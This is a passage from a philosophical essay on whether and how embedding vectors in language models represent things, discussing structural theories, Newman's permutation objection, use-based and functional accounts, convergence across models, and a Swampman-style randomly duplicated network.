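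### Structure and the permutation objection

According to a structural theory, vectors get their meaning from their relations to one another. They represent colours, for example, if those relations mirror the relations among colours. There is evidence of such mirroring. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a study in which GPT-3, given a few colour words and the codes computer screens use to display those colours, produced suitable codes for other colour words.

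The mathematician Max Newman raised the main difficulty in 1928, in a reply to Bertrand Russell. Take three vectors that lie on a line at 0, 1 and 4. On the standard colour wheel, red is at 0°, orange at 30° and green at 120°. Three towns lie along a road at 0, 10 and 40 kilometres. The table compares the distances:

| Vectors | Distance | Red, orange, green | Three towns | Green, red, orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
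| 1 and 2 | 1 | 30° | 10 km | 120° |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 90° | 30 km | 30° |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 120° | 40 km | 90° |

The vectors mirror both the colours and the towns perfectly. The last column pairs the same vectors with the colours in a different order, and the angles no longer match. But we can invent a quantity, the "gap", and stipulate that it is 1 for green and red, 3 for red and orange, and 4 for green and orange. The gaps then match the distances exactly. We can do the same for all six ways of pairing the vectors with the colours, and for a spoon, the planet Mars and the number 7. If a structural theory requires only that some relation among the things matches the relation among the vectors, any three things meet the requirement. Using a million vectors would not help, because we could stipulate gaps for any million things.

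*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) argues that the objection works only against this very weak requirement. If the relation must be difference in hue, only one of the six pairings fits. This rules out the invented gaps but not the towns, because we still need a reason why hue is the right relation for these vectors and distance by road is not. Answering "because they represent colours" would assume what we are trying to explain.

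Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that structure may be enough in special cases. The meaning of "and" plausibly consists in how it connects sentences, so a model that has learned those connections may have learned its whole meaning. Piantadosi and Hill go much further and hold that a word's meaning generally comes from its role among other words. They point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent. But changing one part of such a network of roles could change every meaning in it. Many different networks are also internally consistent, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that something outside the network must determine which one fits our world.

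### Relations that the network uses

A better answer is that a relation among vectors represents something only if the network uses that relation in its computation. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which represents the streets when someone navigates with it but not when someone only uses it to mop up milk.

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, applies this idea to the parts of a transformer. Token numbers are arbitrary labels for tokens, since the relations among the numbers don't mirror anything. Attention, however, takes dot products between vectors, which gives later steps access to the relations between those vectors. A recurrent network compresses everything it has read into one vector, and Mallory argues that it has no operation for comparing embeddings with one another. Even if its embeddings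 were arranged exactly like a transformer's, the arrangement would not represent anything.

This also indicates which relations to look at, namely those that determine the attention scores, which may differ from the cosines.

Mallory originally required each vector to correspond to a different thing, but now accepts a weaker condition called a homomorphism. A mapping f from vectors to things is a homomorphism if the relation R holds between two vectors exactly when the corresponding relation R′ holds between the things:

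R(x₁, x₂) if and only if R′(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Two vectors can then stand for the same thing, as those for "sofa" and "couch" presumably do.

How a model uses its vectors helps determine whether they represent colours or towns, but only if we look beyond the attention head, which computes the same scores in either case. If the scores help the model answer correctly that orange is closer to red than to green, we have reason to say that they represent hue. But judging an answer correct requires a standard of success, which might come from a history of selection or from the behaviour that the internal state makes possible. The structural theory therefore needs a functional theory to determine which domain the vectors represent.

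### What convergence leaves open

Separately trained models agree to some extent on which items are similar, and Huh and colleagues took this as a sign that the models are converging on a model of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use the disjunction problem to argue that such agreement can't show what the models represent. Suppose two models each have a state that responds to dogs, to the patterns of light that dogs reflect and, in poor light, to some horses. Even if the models agree perfectly in these responses, each state might be about dogs, about patterns of light, or about "dog or horse in poor light". The agreement fits a more modest conclusion, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

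Landau and Keren cite, as a practical example of their worry, Gröger and colleagues' finding that larger models can score as more similar by chance. But chance agreement is a separate problem, because better statistics can correct for it, while the disjunction problem would remain even if the agreement were perfect and not due to chance.

They propose studying what a state does in a particular task and which later parts of the network use it. This could reveal categories that people would not have thought to look for. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the content of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien", because training rewards whatever distinctions help with prediction, and these need not be the ones people make.

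### A vector that arrives by chance

We can compare the theories on a single case. Suppose a trained model's embedding for "dog" is (0.8, 0.6), as in the tiny network, and one row of a new network's embedding table happens to be randomly initialized to the same two numbers.

On a causal theory, the match is irrelevant, because a random number generator produced the vector and dogs had no part in it. An untrained vector can still carry information in another way. If the row belongs to the token "dog", the vector appears whenever someone types "dog", so it carries information about that word and, through the person typing, perhaps a little about dogs. But any other vector in that row would carry the same information, and if (0.8, 0.6) were in the row for "carburettor", it would carry information about carburettors.

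A randomly initialized embedding vector has no content under a functional theory based on selection. Nothing has selected it for anything, so it isn't supposed to indicate anything and can't be wrong. It also has no content under a structural theory, because a single vector has no pattern of relations, and the random vectors around it do not place it near "puppy" or far from "car". Even if the relations across the entire embedding table matched those in the world by luck, the random layers above it would not use them to do anything successfully.

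Now suppose that every parameter of the new network matches the trained network's. This is possible but extremely unlikely. If each of a billion parameters were equally likely to take any of 65,536 values, the odds against it would be a number with about 4.8 billion digits. The duplicate would give the same answers as the trained model and respond the same way to every experiment on its activations.

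Donald Davidson described a similar case in 1987, in which lightning in a swamp happens to produce an exact copy of a person, called Swampman. Theories that require a history of selection imply that Swampman's states are about nothing, which *Making AI Intelligible* calls "an arguably bad result". They imply the same about the duplicate network. Kripke's theory initially has the same implication for the network, since no chain of speakers leads to it. But if a user then typed a name into the prompt and the network repeated it, the prompt might connect the network to such a chain, at least if Pepp is right that repetition is enough.

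Yetman's account gives a different answer because it doesn't mention history. It offers four conditions that are together sufficient for a state R to represent a feature z:

- R carries information about z.
- The system can use that information.
- Using it enables robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt. The behaviour need not be successful.
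- R is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman measures information as H(R) − H(R|z), the amount by which knowing z reduces the entropy H, or uncertainty, of R. If half of all prompts mention a dog and R is active for exactly those prompts, knowing whether a prompt mentions a dog reduces the uncertainty about R from one bit to zero, so R carries one bit. The duplicate would meet all four conditions as soon as people began to use it, while the lone random vector would fail at least the last three. Yetman leaves open whether such states represent the world or only text. A structural theory that requires only present use would also treat the duplicate and the original alike.

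On accounts like these, a vector's meaning could be independent of both interpreters and training, but only in a network that arose by chance or that someone built by hand. It would still depend on the rest of the network. On theories that require a history of selection, meaning could not be independent of training even in such a network.

Shea takes a position between these. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that a newly formed Swampman has no settled content but holds that it would gain some as it interacted with its surroundings and learned from feedback. A duplicate network that went on training could gain content in the same way. If its parameters stayed fixed, it could learn only within a conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such learning can give a model's states functions that involve the world, but these functions would last no longer than the conversation.
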